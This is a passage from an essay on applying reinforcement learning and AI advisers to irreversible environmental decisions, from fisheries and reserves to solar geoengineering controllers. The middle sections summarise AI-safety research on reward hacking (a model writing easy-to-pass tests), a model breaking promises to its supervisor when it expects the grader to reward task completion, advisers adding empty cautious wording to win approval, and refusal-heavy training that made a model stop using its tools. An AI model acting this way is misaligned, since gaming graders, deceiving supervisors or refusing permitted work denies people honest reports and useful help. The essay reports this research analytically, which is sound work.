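Chapman and colleagues warn that a policy trained in one environment rarely copes with even small changes to it. Different units of measurement can be enough to make it fail. The simulated disturbances may also be too mild. Quintero Ossa and colleagues added random disturbances to represent events such as marine heatwaves, then tested each policy on ten different draws. The final species counts were identical across the draws because the disturbances were too weak to move any species into another risk category. Training in such a simulator can't prepare a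 policy for a decade of severe disturbances.

#### Training on many simulators

One remedy is to vary the simulator's growth rates, weather, survey errors and form of equations from episode to episode. Developers can also train a second network to find the changes that most reduce the policy's performance.

Suppose the policy for the fishery in the first section trains half the time with a stock that replaces 15,000 tonnes a year and half the time with one that replaces 5,000. If it receives only the latest survey, it has to use the same rule for both stocks. If it receives past surveys and catches as well, it can learn to cut the limit when the stock shrinks faster than the 15,000-tonne stock would. It may also learn to set an early catch limit that helps show which stock it is managing, which is active learning without an explicit Bayesian calculation.

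Varying the simulator makes training harder, though. When Dsouza and colleagues gave their forest policy a new site and climate in every episode, standard methods for balancing carbon against permafrost failed. A simple method that selected which sites to train on did better. All the sites also used the same physics equations, so an error in those equations would affect every site. The mix of simulators also acts as a set of probabilities, as it does in robust decision making. A policy trained on nine productive fish stocks for every poor one will tend to fish as if a poor stock were unlikely.

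#### Learning from records

Offline RL learns from past decisions and their results, so it needs neither live experiments nor a ready-made simulator. *MOOR*, by Ju, Kurniawati and colleagues, presents a version for fisheries. The method uses records of catch and fishing effort to estimate the initial stock, its growth rate, the largest stock the sea can support and how easily boats catch the fish. It then solves the resulting POMDP.

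The method was tested on three simulated fisheries, with 50 records from each. In two of them, the estimates were almost perfect. In the third, three of the four estimates were off by about 10%, but the errors partly cancelled out, and the resulting policy earned only about 3% less than one based on the true model.

These conditions were very favourable, because the catch records contained no noise, the method used the right form of growth equation, and the simulated fleet varied its effort at random, which is ideal for learning what effort does. Real managers seldom vary their actions at random, which is probably why decades of American duck surveys have revealed so little about the effects of hunting. Managers may also cut catches because a stock is falling, and an algorithm that doesn't account for this could attribute the decline to the low catches.

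The small amount of data is also a problem. Researchers have used offline RL to learn sepsis treatments from the records of many hospital patients, but a fishery that keeps yearly records takes fifty years to produce fifty of them, and conditions may have changed by then. Chapman and colleagues suggest using historical records to supplement and check training in simulators, which seems the most realistic use of such records.

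### How close recent systems are to field use

Reinforcement learning (RL) policies trained in simulators have worked in the real world in other fields. Chapman and colleagues describe one that trained on simulated winds and then steered a high-altitude balloon over the Pacific for 39 days. Most of the environmental work of 2025 and 2026 is still in simulation, and the systems closest to practical use have fast feedback.

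The Danish gate controller, for example, can act every ten minutes and retrains every six hours, when a new forecast arrives. Its digital twin treats the fjord as a flat surface and uses monthly averages for the streams that feed it, so it wouldn't capture a sudden snowmelt. But the operators would see that error in the water level within days and could correct the twin. Human operators still run the gates, although the learned controllers, unlike a simpler baseline controller, met the safety requirements in simulated tests with normal, high and low seas.

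*Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for RL, includes a dam that must meet daily water demand without overflowing. PPO prevented overflows much more effectively than the rules it was compared with. *Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression* (2026) trains a policy to direct firefighting helicopters, rewarding it for putting out burning cells and stopping the fire from spreading. Those goals are sensible during a fire, but pursuing them for decades would repeat the mistake of the old suppression policy.

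Policies for slower problems are much further from practical use. *Spread of Chronic Wasting Disease under Stochastic Environmental Conditions* (Yin, Marrero and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy with a memory to control a fatal disease of deer. Infected deer can spread the disease during an incubation period of one to three years, and the infectious proteins persist in the environment. The policy could change the hunting rate and decontaminate the land. Using both brought the disease close to zero in simulations without random variation. When random variation was included, the policy contained the disease in about 80% of runs and allowed large outbreaks in about 10%, and it became less reliable as the variation increased.

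The policy relied mainly on sustained decontamination. In practice, intensive decontamination is usually limited to deer farms, so a policy for wild herds may depend on something no agency can do. Before training starts, a developer should ask field staff whether they could carry out every action in the simulator for as long as the policy might require.

Work on reserve planning has come somewhat closer to informing a real decision. Guevara, Rowden and Silvestro (2025), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Assist Marine Spatial Planning*, used CAPTAIN to identify priority areas in New Zealand's waters and compared them with the existing marine reserves. They found that the tool could drastically change where reserves go, but they call the work a proof of concept and want human experts to remain involved. Quintero Ossa and colleagues likewise intend such tools to inform planners, because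 the simulator omits the legal and political steps needed to protect a recommended cell.

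## Making the system weigh permanent loss

A policy that maximises average reward will allow a small chance of wiping out a species if the usual result is good enough. Developers can change this by changing what they reward. Economists and ecologists already use fixed limits and measures of the worst outcomes in work on forests, fisheries and reserves. AI safety researchers have developed penalties for closing off future options, but have tested them mostly in small artificial worlds. Training advisers built on language models is a separate problem, because developers can't wait decades for an ecosystem to respond.

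### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The simplest change is to make each extra unit of reward count for less than the one before, as Montealegre-Mora and colleagues did when they raised each year's walleye catch to the power 0.6. Catches of 16 one year and 0 the next then score 5.3 in total, while catches of 8 in both years score 7.0.

This discourages boom and bust, but it gives a permanent loss no special weight. A year without a catch scores 0 whether the manager has closed the fishery to let it recover or there are no fish left. Another common choice is to take the logarithm of the catch, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so even a one-year closure that saves the stock scores as infinitely bad unless the analyst adjusts the formula.

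Conditional value at risk (CVaR) considers only the bad outcomes. For a result R and a share α, it is

CVaR = E[R | R is among the worst α of outcomes]

*Severe and frequent extreme weather events undermine economic adaptation gains* uses the CVaR of yearly income to choose tree species for a forest. *A safety rule approach to surveillance and eradication of biological invasions* applies the same idea to the cost of finding and removing an invasive species. The table applies it to the rare bird release discussed earlier, with α at 25%.

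| Option | Average result | Average of the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 12 | −120 |
| Trial that is right 80% of the time | 26 | −36 |
| Perfect trial | 43 | −5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

Never releasing the birds is best when judged by the worst quarter alone, but only because the example scores it 0 in every future. That score leaves out the chance that the birds die out where they are. A tail measure will nearly always favour inaction if the analyst doesn't count the losses inaction causes. A manager can also average the two columns, which ranks the perfect trial first with 19 but puts the 80% trial, at −5, below never releasing.

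In *Resilient tree-planting strategies for carbon dioxide removal*, Cho, Aglonucci and colleagues (2025) used CVaR to plan where the United Kingdom could plant trees to remove 12 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050. They simulated 4,000 combinations of future climate and prices. The plan with the best average result, a gain of about £1 billion, had a 9% chance of losing more than £10 billion, compared with 5% for the plan with the best CVaR. The CVaR plan replaced some of the riskiest broadleaf planting in the south with conifers in the north, but it gave up the largest possible gains.

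Much of the risk remained, because climate and farm prices affect every planting site at once. The calculation also needs a probability for each future, which experts can't agree on under deep uncertainty. CVaR measures how bad an outcome is, but it doesn't distinguish permanent losses from those a country can recover from, such as losing £10 billion.

Whether a permanent loss counts as large depends on what the analyst measures. *Climate Change Impacts on the Tree of Life* looks at the evolutionary history of corals. A branch of that history is lost when every species on it dies out. If two sister species each have an 80% chance of extinction and the risks are independent, the chance of losing their shared branch is 64%. In the paper's hypothetical case, the plan that saved the most history on average also had a high chance of a large loss, while another plan avoided the worst cases and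 saved only slightly less on average.

In reinforcement learning, a tail measure can help only if the simulator produces bad futures. Quintero Ossa and colleagues trained one version of their policy for New Zealand's marine reserves on only the worst quarter of its episodes, and another on all of them. The version trained on the worst episodes left two species in the projected "endangered" category, while the other left none. They report that training on the worst episodes improved nothing, but their results show that it left fewer species vulnerable (8 instead of 10) and near-threatened (20 instead of 28). The comparison is weak evidence because each version was trained only once.

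The more basic problem was that the simulator's disturbances were mild, so the worst quarter of outcomes differed little from the rest. Developers should check how widely outcomes vary before using this kind of training.

### Setting limits on harm

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm separate from reward. The policy must earn as much expected reward J_r as it can while keeping expected harm J_c at or below a limit d. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way of solving it:

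min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Here π is the policy and λ is the weight on harm. Training raises the weight while the policy exceeds the limit on harm and lowers it when the policy is below the limit. The manager therefore chooses a limit, such as a 5% chance of collapse, and doesn't have to put a value on a fish stock. If no policy can meet the limit, the weight keeps rising until reward hardly matters and the policy just minimises harm. That may be right for a species close to extinction, but the software should show the manager that the limit can't be met.

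*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that the limit applies only to the average over many episodes. Suppose a fish stock may spend an average of one year per century below its recovery threshold. A policy meets this limit if it leaves the stock below the threshold for the whole century in one run out of a hundred and never does so in the others, even for a year. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the CVaR of harm instead. Under this policy, the stock spends an average of 20 years below the threshold in the worst 5% of runs, so a one-year limit on that average would rule the policy out.

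The standard formula also discounts harm. At a discount factor of 0.95, a collapse that counts as 1 today counts as less than 0.05 in year 59, so a policy that is certain to destroy the stock that year still meets a limit of 0.05. Developers should therefore count permanent harm without discounting it.

Software can enforce a limit on actions exactly. The dam simulator in *Gym4ReaL* calculates the range of feasible water releases every hour and includes a minimum flow of 5 cubic metres per second, but it handles floods and shortages through weights in the reward. Canada's precautionary fishing rule, in the standard form that Montealegre-Mora and colleagues tested, bans fishing when the surveyed stock is below 40% of a reference level and reaches its maximum catch share at 80%.

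These limits control what the manager does, but they don't guarantee the result. For example, a fishing ban that starts too late won't save the stock.

### Penalties for closing off the future

A limit works only for harms that somebody has thought to list. In the late 2010s, AI safety researchers looked for a penalty that would also cover the rest. If a robot's task is to cross a room quickly, for example, it shouldn't break a vase on the way, even if its reward never mentions vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the system this score at each step:

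r − β·d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures what the system has closed off, and β is the weight of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, compares the present state with a baseline state:

d = (1/N) Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(present, s), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states s. In the simplest case, R is 1 if the system can still reach s and 0 if it can't, so d is the share of states that are reachable in the baseline but that the system's actions have made unreachable.

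Krakovna and colleagues also tested a simpler penalty based only on whether the system can still return to the baseline. Any irreversible action receives the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. In conservation, this penalty would give a system no reason to protect a second species after losing the first.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which uses goals instead of states:

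penalty = Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)|

Q_i(a) is how well the system could still achieve goal i after action a, and Q_i(nothing) is how well it could achieve that goal after doing nothing. The goals can be random, and in the tests five were enough to prevent side effects, probably because serious damage makes many goals harder to achieve.

#### A worked example

Suppose an agency can drain a whole wetland for farming (option A) or farm only its dry edge (option B). Option A yields 50 but rules out 40% of the states the wetland could otherwise reach. Option B yields 35 and rules out none. A scores 50 − 0.4β and B scores 35, so B scores higher when β exceeds 37.5.

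The agency cannot determine β by measuring the wetland. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designers really wanted, but a real wetland has no such score. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it until the system does something useful. This reduces the risk of harmful action but can delay an urgent rescue.

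The 40% depends on how the modeller describes the wetland. Suppose a state records only whether each of ten species is present. The first extinction makes half of all states unreachable, because no later state can include that species. The second removes another quarter, and the tenth removes only 0.1%. The penalty for an extinction therefore shrinks as fewer species remain, and it is the same for a rare frog as for a parasite. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. People would have to provide those weights, so they would still do some of the listing that the penalty was meant to avoid.

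#### When doing nothing causes the loss

The baseline matters even more in conservation. Both research groups favoured comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, so doing nothing is never penalised.

Now suppose the wetland is drying out and will lose 60% of its reachable states if nobody acts. Restoring its water costs 10 and keeps them all reachable. The table shows the scores for β = 40.

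| What the penalty counts | Do nothing | Restore the water |
|---|---|---|
| States lost compared with inaction | 0 | −10 |
| Any change compared with inaction | 0 | −34 |
| States lost compared with the starting state | −24 | −10 |

If the penalty is measured against inaction, letting the wetland dry out incurs none, so the system does nothing and saves its money. If any change counts, including a gain in options, as in Turner and colleagues' design, restoring the wetland also incurs a penalty of 24 for keeping open the states that would have closed. They chose this design to discourage a robot from disabling its own off switch, which also keeps more options open. If the penalty is measured against the starting state instead, doing nothing incurs a penalty of 24 and the system chooses restoration.

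Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge the problem with measuring the penalty against inaction. A self-driving car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing, so it would receive no penalty for spilling coffee. Conservation agencies are often in a similar position, because many of their decisions concern a species or habitat already in decline. The last Christmas Island pipistrelles went extinct through inaction, so the penalty for leaving them in the wild would have been zero.

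Measuring change against the starting state penalises changes that the system didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Systems that measured relative reachability or attainable utility against the starting state took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. A conservation system might similarly try to stop a river from changing course. The penalty would also discourage permanently removing an invasive crab that was present at the start.

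An agency can avoid the worst problems of both by listing the permanent losses it cares about, such as the extinction of a native species, and applying a penalty for each one, whatever the cause. For side effects not on the list, it can count only losses relative to doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest using a better default than doing nothing, such as following the road in the car example. An agency could use its existing recovery plan as the default, if that plan works.

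#### Effects that come later

Comparing the outcomes of action and inaction after only one step misses slow damage. If a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. Both groups therefore compared two forecasts, one starting from the action and the other from doing nothing. The version of attainable utility preservation that learned without such forecasts failed a test in which the harm came two steps later.

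The forecasts for a species release might have to cover a century, so the penalty can be no more accurate than the simulator's long-range predictions. Krakovna and colleagues' formula also discounts later steps, so a state that becomes unreachable decades after the action may add very little to the penalty.

#### Later work

The original methods don't scale well. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states. An ecosystem with ten species at ten levels of abundance has 10 billion states, and so about 10²⁰ pairs. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a test environment for side effects, concluded that both penalties needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made some progress by using a single random goal. Their system completed its task in more complex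 simulations and avoided many side effects.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a network to recognise irreversible actions from experience. They defined an action's reversibility as the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to the state before it. The network estimates this by predicting which of two observations from the same run, presented in random order, came first. If its predictions are nearly always correct, the change between the observations is probably hard to undo.

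One version of the method subtracts a penalty for irreversible changes, and the other rejects actions that would cause them and picks again. In a small simulated world where grass turns brown when the system steps on it, the second version learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass, even during training. The first version improved performance on Sokoban, a puzzle in which boxes can get stuck permanently.

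The method compares observations within a fixed time window. *Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that this hides recoveries that take longer. With a two-year window, undergrowth that returns five years after a prescribed burn would seem permanently lost. Long-term trends would also cause errors. If the observations include atmospheric carbon dioxide, which rises every year, the network can put any two years in order. Every action would then look irreversible, including doing nothing, and the version that rejects irreversible actions would have no options left.

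*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a side-effect penalty on language models. AI agents working on software could do favours for one team that might harm an absent team. Penalising harm reduced the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. Feedback about the later effects of their changes helped the agents keep granting favours in safer ways, but an ecosystem seldom provides such feedback quickly.

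All these tests used grids, games or software tasks, so they don't show how such penalties would work in a realistic ecosystem model or a real ecosystem.

### Training advisers before the results arrive

A developer could train a language-model adviser on the results of its advice, but those results arrive late and depend partly on luck. In the bird example, releasing the birds now scores 100 if they are safe, while running a perfect trial first scores 75. The birds are safe in 60% of cases, so releasing them now usually scores higher, even though the trial is much better on average. Training on only a few results could easily reward an adviser that recommends immediate release.

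The alternative is to reward good reasoning from the evidence available at the time. A reviewer can check within days whether the adviser identified the irreversible step, estimated the losses from acting and from waiting, and suggested a trial whose result could change the decision.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method that fits this approach, although they designed it for another purpose. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, it gets credit only for

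r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. In one experiment, the researchers let a fixed model finish the task and used the result as the approval, and cheating returned.

MONA is meant to prevent cheating that takes several steps. In one test, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs. A system that sets catch limits could cheat in a similar way if it also chose the survey sites later used to judge those limits, because it could learn to pick places where fish are plentiful. Under MONA, the later survey results would not add to its reward for picking those sites.

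MONA's drawback is that the system can't learn a good strategy that its overseers fail to recognise, and it also learns their mistakes. In 1935, for example, a panel of leading Australian scientists would probably have approved the release of the cane toad. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from prediction markets or whole research projects instead of quick opinions. A research project on the toad might have included a fenced trial. They don't recommend MONA for current AI systems, and their experiments covered only two-step language tasks and a small grid world.

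#### Caution in the wording only

MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as telling reviewers what they want to hear. An adviser that writes a single report takes only one step, so the method offers little protection where an agency would most need it. If reviewers like caution, the adviser can earn approval by adding a sentence about irreversible risks to any recommendation, good or bad.

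Training can also produce an adviser that avoids action altogether. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small language models to ask for confirmation before any action they couldn't undo, such as sending an email. The habit carried over only partly to tools the models hadn't seen in training, because they had linked it to particular tool names. The larger problem was that examples of refusals in public training data taught one model not to use its tools at all, which cut its score on a standard test from 88.0 to 31.4. Removing those examples raised the score to 84.8. An adviser trained on many examples of "more research is needed" might similarly learn to always recommend waiting.

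A more serious objection is that a model may learn to please whoever grades it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents, some describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task and others describing a grader that rewarded honesty. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

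| Stage of training | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended mostly on its estimate of the grader's preferences. Nobody has shown the same effect for environmental advice, but an AI adviser that learned caution because its graders preferred it might stop being cautious with an official who seems to want a quick approval.

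Developers can at least avoid rewarding the adviser for cautious wording alone. They can train it on pairs of cases that read almost the same but need different answers. For example, a bat population might be falling by 2% a year in one case, which leaves time for a trial, and by 50% a year in the other, where the agency should start catching bats now. If the adviser earns a reward only when it gets both cases right, always urging caution earns nothing. Graders can also score the recommended action, its date and its triggers without seeing the surrounding prose.

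This would make it harder to earn approval with empty phrases, but a model that is good at predicting what graders want could still pass. Developers therefore also need to test how it behaves when nothing indicates that it is being graded.

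## Running a slow system continuously: the case of solar geoengineering

Cooling the climate with aerosols would require a new decision at least once a year for many decades, each made before the earlier ones had taken full effect. Researchers have used automatic controllers to make these decisions in climate simulations. Nobody has used one on the real climate, but the simulations show how well a controller can run a slow system and what can make it fail.

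### How the injection works

Stratospheric aerosol injection means putting fine particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather, where they reflect sunlight. Most simulations use sulphur dioxide, a gas that turns into reflective droplets. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in the same way. In *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026) estimate that reflecting about 1% of incoming sunlight would offset the effect of the greenhouse gases added since 1850. They work for Stardust, a company developing such a system.

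The particles fall out within a year or two, so someone has to keep replacing them for as long as people want the cooling. Carbon dioxide stays in the air far longer, and the particles don't remove it.

### A controller with three targets

In 2017, Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, ran a controller in a detailed climate model from 2020 to 2099, with greenhouse gas emissions staying very high. Once a year, it adjusted the amount of sulphur dioxide injected at four latitudes, 15 and 30 degrees north and south. It tried to hold three things at their 2020 levels:

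- the world's average surface temperature
- the temperature difference between the northern and southern hemispheres
- the temperature difference between the equator and the poles

Earlier simulations had shown that controlling average temperature isn't enough. Injecting aerosols only in the tropics leaves the poles too warm and tends to cool the Northern Hemisphere more than the Southern, which can shift rainfall.

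The controller starts each year with a forecast of how much aerosol it will need. It then adds a correction:

correction = kₚ × (this year's error) + kᵢ × (sum of all errors so far)

The error is the gap between the measured temperature and the target, and kₚ and kᵢ are fixed numbers, called gains, that set how strongly the controller reacts. If the world is 0.2 °C too warm in the first year, the gains used in the paper give a correction of about 0.9 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. If it is still 0.2 °C too warm in year two, the sum of the errors so far has doubled and the correction rises to about 1.3 million tonnes. If the error has gone by then, the sum still keeps about 0.45 million tonnes in place, which stops the warmth from returning immediately.

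In the model, this typically kept the average temperature within about 0.2 °C of its target for 80 years. By 2099, that took 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, and the aerosol layer blocked far more light than the one left by the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

Kravitz and colleagues based their forecast on 10-year simulations, which were too short to show how the Southern Ocean responds, and it overestimated the yearly growth in aerosol by about 40%. The yearly corrections made up for this error. The main argument for feedback is that a controller can reach a target this way without an accurate model of the system.

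The controller regulates only what it measures, though. Its targets were yearly averages, and aerosols can't reflect sunlight during a polar winter, so high latitudes ended up too cool in summer and too warm in winter. Global rainfall also fell below its 2020 level. The designers tested the controller only on the model they had used to build it, and they call that test insufficient.

Researchers still rely on this controller design. *Impacts of Sulfate Injection Geoengineering on Particulate Matter* (2026), for example, uses simulations run with it to study air pollution. The controller isn't AI in the modern sense, because its gains never change and it doesn't learn from experience.

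### Why delay limits the strength of a correction

A much simpler controller shows what delay does. Let x be the temperature error, k the share of the error that the controller tries to remove each year, and d the age in years of the measurement it uses:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

The error dies away only if the correction strength k is below 2cos(πd/(2d+1)), where d is the delay in years. The limit is 2 with no delay, about 0.28 with a delay of five years and about 0.15 with ten. Doubling a long delay roughly halves the strongest correction the controller can safely make.

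The table follows a world that has been 1 °C too warm for several years when the controller starts.

| Year | No delay, k = 0.5 | Five-year delay, k = 0.5 | Five-year delay, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.03 | −1.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −2.25 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 17 | 0.00 | 4.63 | −0.08 |

In the middle column, the world reaches its target in year two. But the controller is still reading measurements taken before it started cooling, so it keeps cooling. By year eight the world is 2.25 °C too cold. The controller then overcorrects, and in year 17 the world is 4.6 °C too warm. The players in the beer game made the same mistake when they ordered more beer while earlier orders were still on the way. The gentler correction takes 12 years but barely overshoots.

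A faster computer wouldn't raise the limit on k, because the limit depends on the age of the information. The chosen k also needs a safety margin in case the aerosols are more effective than expected. With a five-year delay, a k of 0.2 is stable, but if the aerosols turn out to be twice as effective as expected, the real value is 0.4 and the swings grow.

The climate begins to respond to a change in sunlight at once but takes a very long time to respond fully. MacMartin, Kravitz and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of the coupled human-climate system*, fitted a simple equation to a full climate model. It implies that if the change in sunlight lasts, about a quarter of the eventual temperature change arrives in the first year and half within eight years. About a quarter is still to come after fifty years.

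They also found that any controller of this kind reacts to natural swings in temperature as well as to warming. It damps the slow swings but makes some of the faster ones larger. Delay makes this trade-off worse:

| Largest acceptable increase in any natural swing | Fastest response, deciding every year | Fastest response, deciding every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 10% | 6.7 years | 11 years |

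The controller's response time is how long it takes to remove about two thirds of an error. When MacMartin and colleagues had the controller make strong corrections, decided every two years, in the full climate model, the temperature swung above and below its target.

Time spent on a political decision counts as delay too. If governments need an extra year to approve each change, the controller has to make smaller corrections. It can partly compensate for the delay by predicting the effect of corrections already under way, but its stability then depends more on how accurate its model is.

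### Optimising the pattern of cooling

*Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay, September 2026) looked for the best places to cool. In a differentiable model, software can calculate how a small change in each input would alter the result, without a separate run for each one. These calculations become unreliable beyond about two weeks because weather is chaotic, so the optimiser worked in 8-day segments.

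The researchers warmed the model's sea surface by 4 °C everywhere. To return the land to its original temperatures, the optimiser chose how much to cool each of five bands of ocean, ran the model for eight days and then chose again. Over two years, it removed 92.3% of the land warming.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers defined that goal.

| Goal | Land warming removed | Reduction in squared temperature error across the land | Rain at the equator |
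|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average land temperature | 93.2% | 12-fold | Much too low |
| Correct temperature in each place as well | 92.3% | 27-fold | Nearly normal |

When the optimiser targeted only the average, it put 34% of its cooling on the equatorial band. That weakened the rising air that brings tropical rain and turned an excess of rain into a shortage of about the same size. An agency that judged the two plans by average land temperature would have chosen the one that dried the equator, because it scored slightly higher. Dubey and colleagues conclude that designers should also check a plan on quantities the optimiser doesn't target.

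Adjusting the cooling every eight days was not measurably better than cooling each band by its average amount throughout. But the pattern of cooling across the bands gave better results than spreading the same total equally among them, and it also outperformed uniform cooling in two other models.

The study leaves out the hardest part of the control problem, which is the ocean's delayed response. It sets sea temperatures directly, whereas real aerosols would dim the sunlight and the ocean would take decades to respond fully. The runs last two or three years, which is too short to test whether the method works with that delay.

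The model also has no aerosols. *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere* (2025) investigates how aerosols may alter tropical clouds and rain without changing the surface temperature, an effect that cooling the sea can't reproduce. Dubey and colleagues note that in earlier aerosol simulations, controllers with a few broad temperature targets restored rainfall only when rainfall was also a target.

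#### Reinforcement learning

*Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold, 2019) proposed training a policy that could adjust many aspects of the injection at once. It argued that existing controllers treat the problem too simply, even though careless injection could have catastrophic effects in some regions. Quan and colleagues published another reinforcement learning study of solar geoengineering in 2025.

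Training a policy takes more computation the more things it can adjust, so Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold suggested using an emulator of a climate model. But an emulator may respond too weakly to warming. In Dubey and colleagues' test, 4 °C of ocean warming heated the land by 3.8 °C and 3.9 °C in two models that include physical equations. In LUCIE, a neural network trained on past weather, the land warmed by only 1.8 °C. A policy trained only in LUCIE would therefore learn from a land response about half as strong as in the other two models.

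The 2017 controller is also hard to improve on for its three targets, and engineers can check its gains by hand. RL is more likely to help with regional or seasonal goals, such as protecting a monsoon. Kravitz and colleagues think their method may be too simple for such goals.

### How long regional effects take to show

Different injection strategies can produce the same average temperature but different regional climates. In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (November 2026) asked how soon one could tell from the surface climate which strategy was in use. They compared five strategies: injection at the equator; at 15, 30 or 60 degrees in both hemispheres; and at several latitudes under a controller with the three targets described above. All five began in 2035 with a target of 1 °C above pre-industrial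 temperatures.

A simple classifier was trained on yearly temperature, rainfall and sea ice from two runs of each strategy and tested on a third. It could reliably distinguish the strategies only 8 to 14 years after injection began. In its best year, it identified 13 of 15 cases correctly, compared with the three expected from guessing. Global average temperature barely helped because every strategy held it at the same level.

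The exact dates are uncertain because the study used one climate model with three runs per strategy, and changing one setting of the classifier moved the date by up to about six years. Petchetti and Visioni point out that easier questions can be answered sooner. In an earlier study, land temperature was enough to determine, after about five years, whether any injection was happening.

Satellites could locate the aerosols much sooner, but they wouldn't show how the aerosols had affected rainfall in a particular country. Waxman and colleagues accept that natural swings in a region's climate can hide the effects of injection for years or decades. A government might therefore blame the injection for a natural drought, or dismiss real harm as bad luck. Meanwhile, a controller that acts once a year would have made 8 to 14 more adjustments.

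### Why stopping is dangerous

If injection stopped suddenly, the particles would clear within a year or two and the warming they had masked would return. If injection had kept the world 1 °C cooler for a very long time, about 0.25 °C would return in the first year after the particles had gone, and a total of 0.44 °C within five years, according to MacMartin and colleagues' equation. In the 2017 simulation, injection was offsetting nearly 5 °C of warming by 2099, so a sudden stop then would have been far worse.

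A gradual phase-out could avoid this. *Solar Geoengineering to Limit the Rate of Temperature Change* (MacMartin, Caldeira and Keith, 2014) showed that a controller can limit the rate of warming while injection winds down, but this takes many decades. On a moderate emissions pathway, limiting warming to 0.1 °C per decade, rather than letting it peak at about 0.3 °C per decade, required 160 years of injection. A higher pathway required nearly twice that.

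Starting a large programme would therefore commit later generations to either a century or more of injection or rapid warming. This makes the programme irreversible in the sense used here, unless carbon removal shortens the commitment. A war or an economic collapse could also ground the aircraft before a phase-out was complete.

#### How much to automate

After a software fault, an injection system would need to keep running at its last approved rate, unlike most machines, which are safest switched off. It would also need spare aircraft and people able to run it by hand.

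Waxman and colleagues want any system to measure the reflected sunlight and adjust it monthly, since the atmosphere's fastest responses take only weeks. AI could reasonably do this within limits, because the next month's measurements would reveal most mistakes. The limits should include a maximum change per year.

The choices of target temperature and injection pattern, however, affect every country, and their results come slowly. As with gene drives, AI should therefore only report on these choices until governments agree on what they want.

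### Whether to develop it at all

Supporters of development argue that cutting emissions will take too long. Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management* cites a United Nations forecast that warming could peak between 2.2 °C and 3.6 °C this century. Waxman and colleagues say that injection may be the only way to limit warming in the coming decades and could be ready within ten years. Kushnir, one of those colleagues, argues in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) that engineered particles can help build the measuring tools that any decision would need. Stardust could profit from both arguments, but they could still be correct.

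Waiting also has drawbacks. *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (Brody, Visioni and colleagues, 2024) compared injection starting in 2035 and in 2045 with the same temperature target. The later start needed about 20% more sulphur dioxide each year, even after surface temperatures had converged, because the Earth had absorbed more heat. Most of the differences in surface climate were small 10 to 25 years after the later start, but the model may not capture permanent losses during the extra decade of warming, such as extinctions or melting ice sheets. However, a later start would do less damage to the ozone layer, because the chemicals that destroy ozone are slowly disappearing.

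The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, an international campaign, opposes even exploring what it calls "planetary techno-fixes" as policy options. Many critics fear that research will make deployment more likely and weaken the pressure to cut emissions. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports researchers' conclusion that international law weighs against using solar geoengineering. But as with the bird release, precaution has to cover the risks of waiting as well as those of acting.

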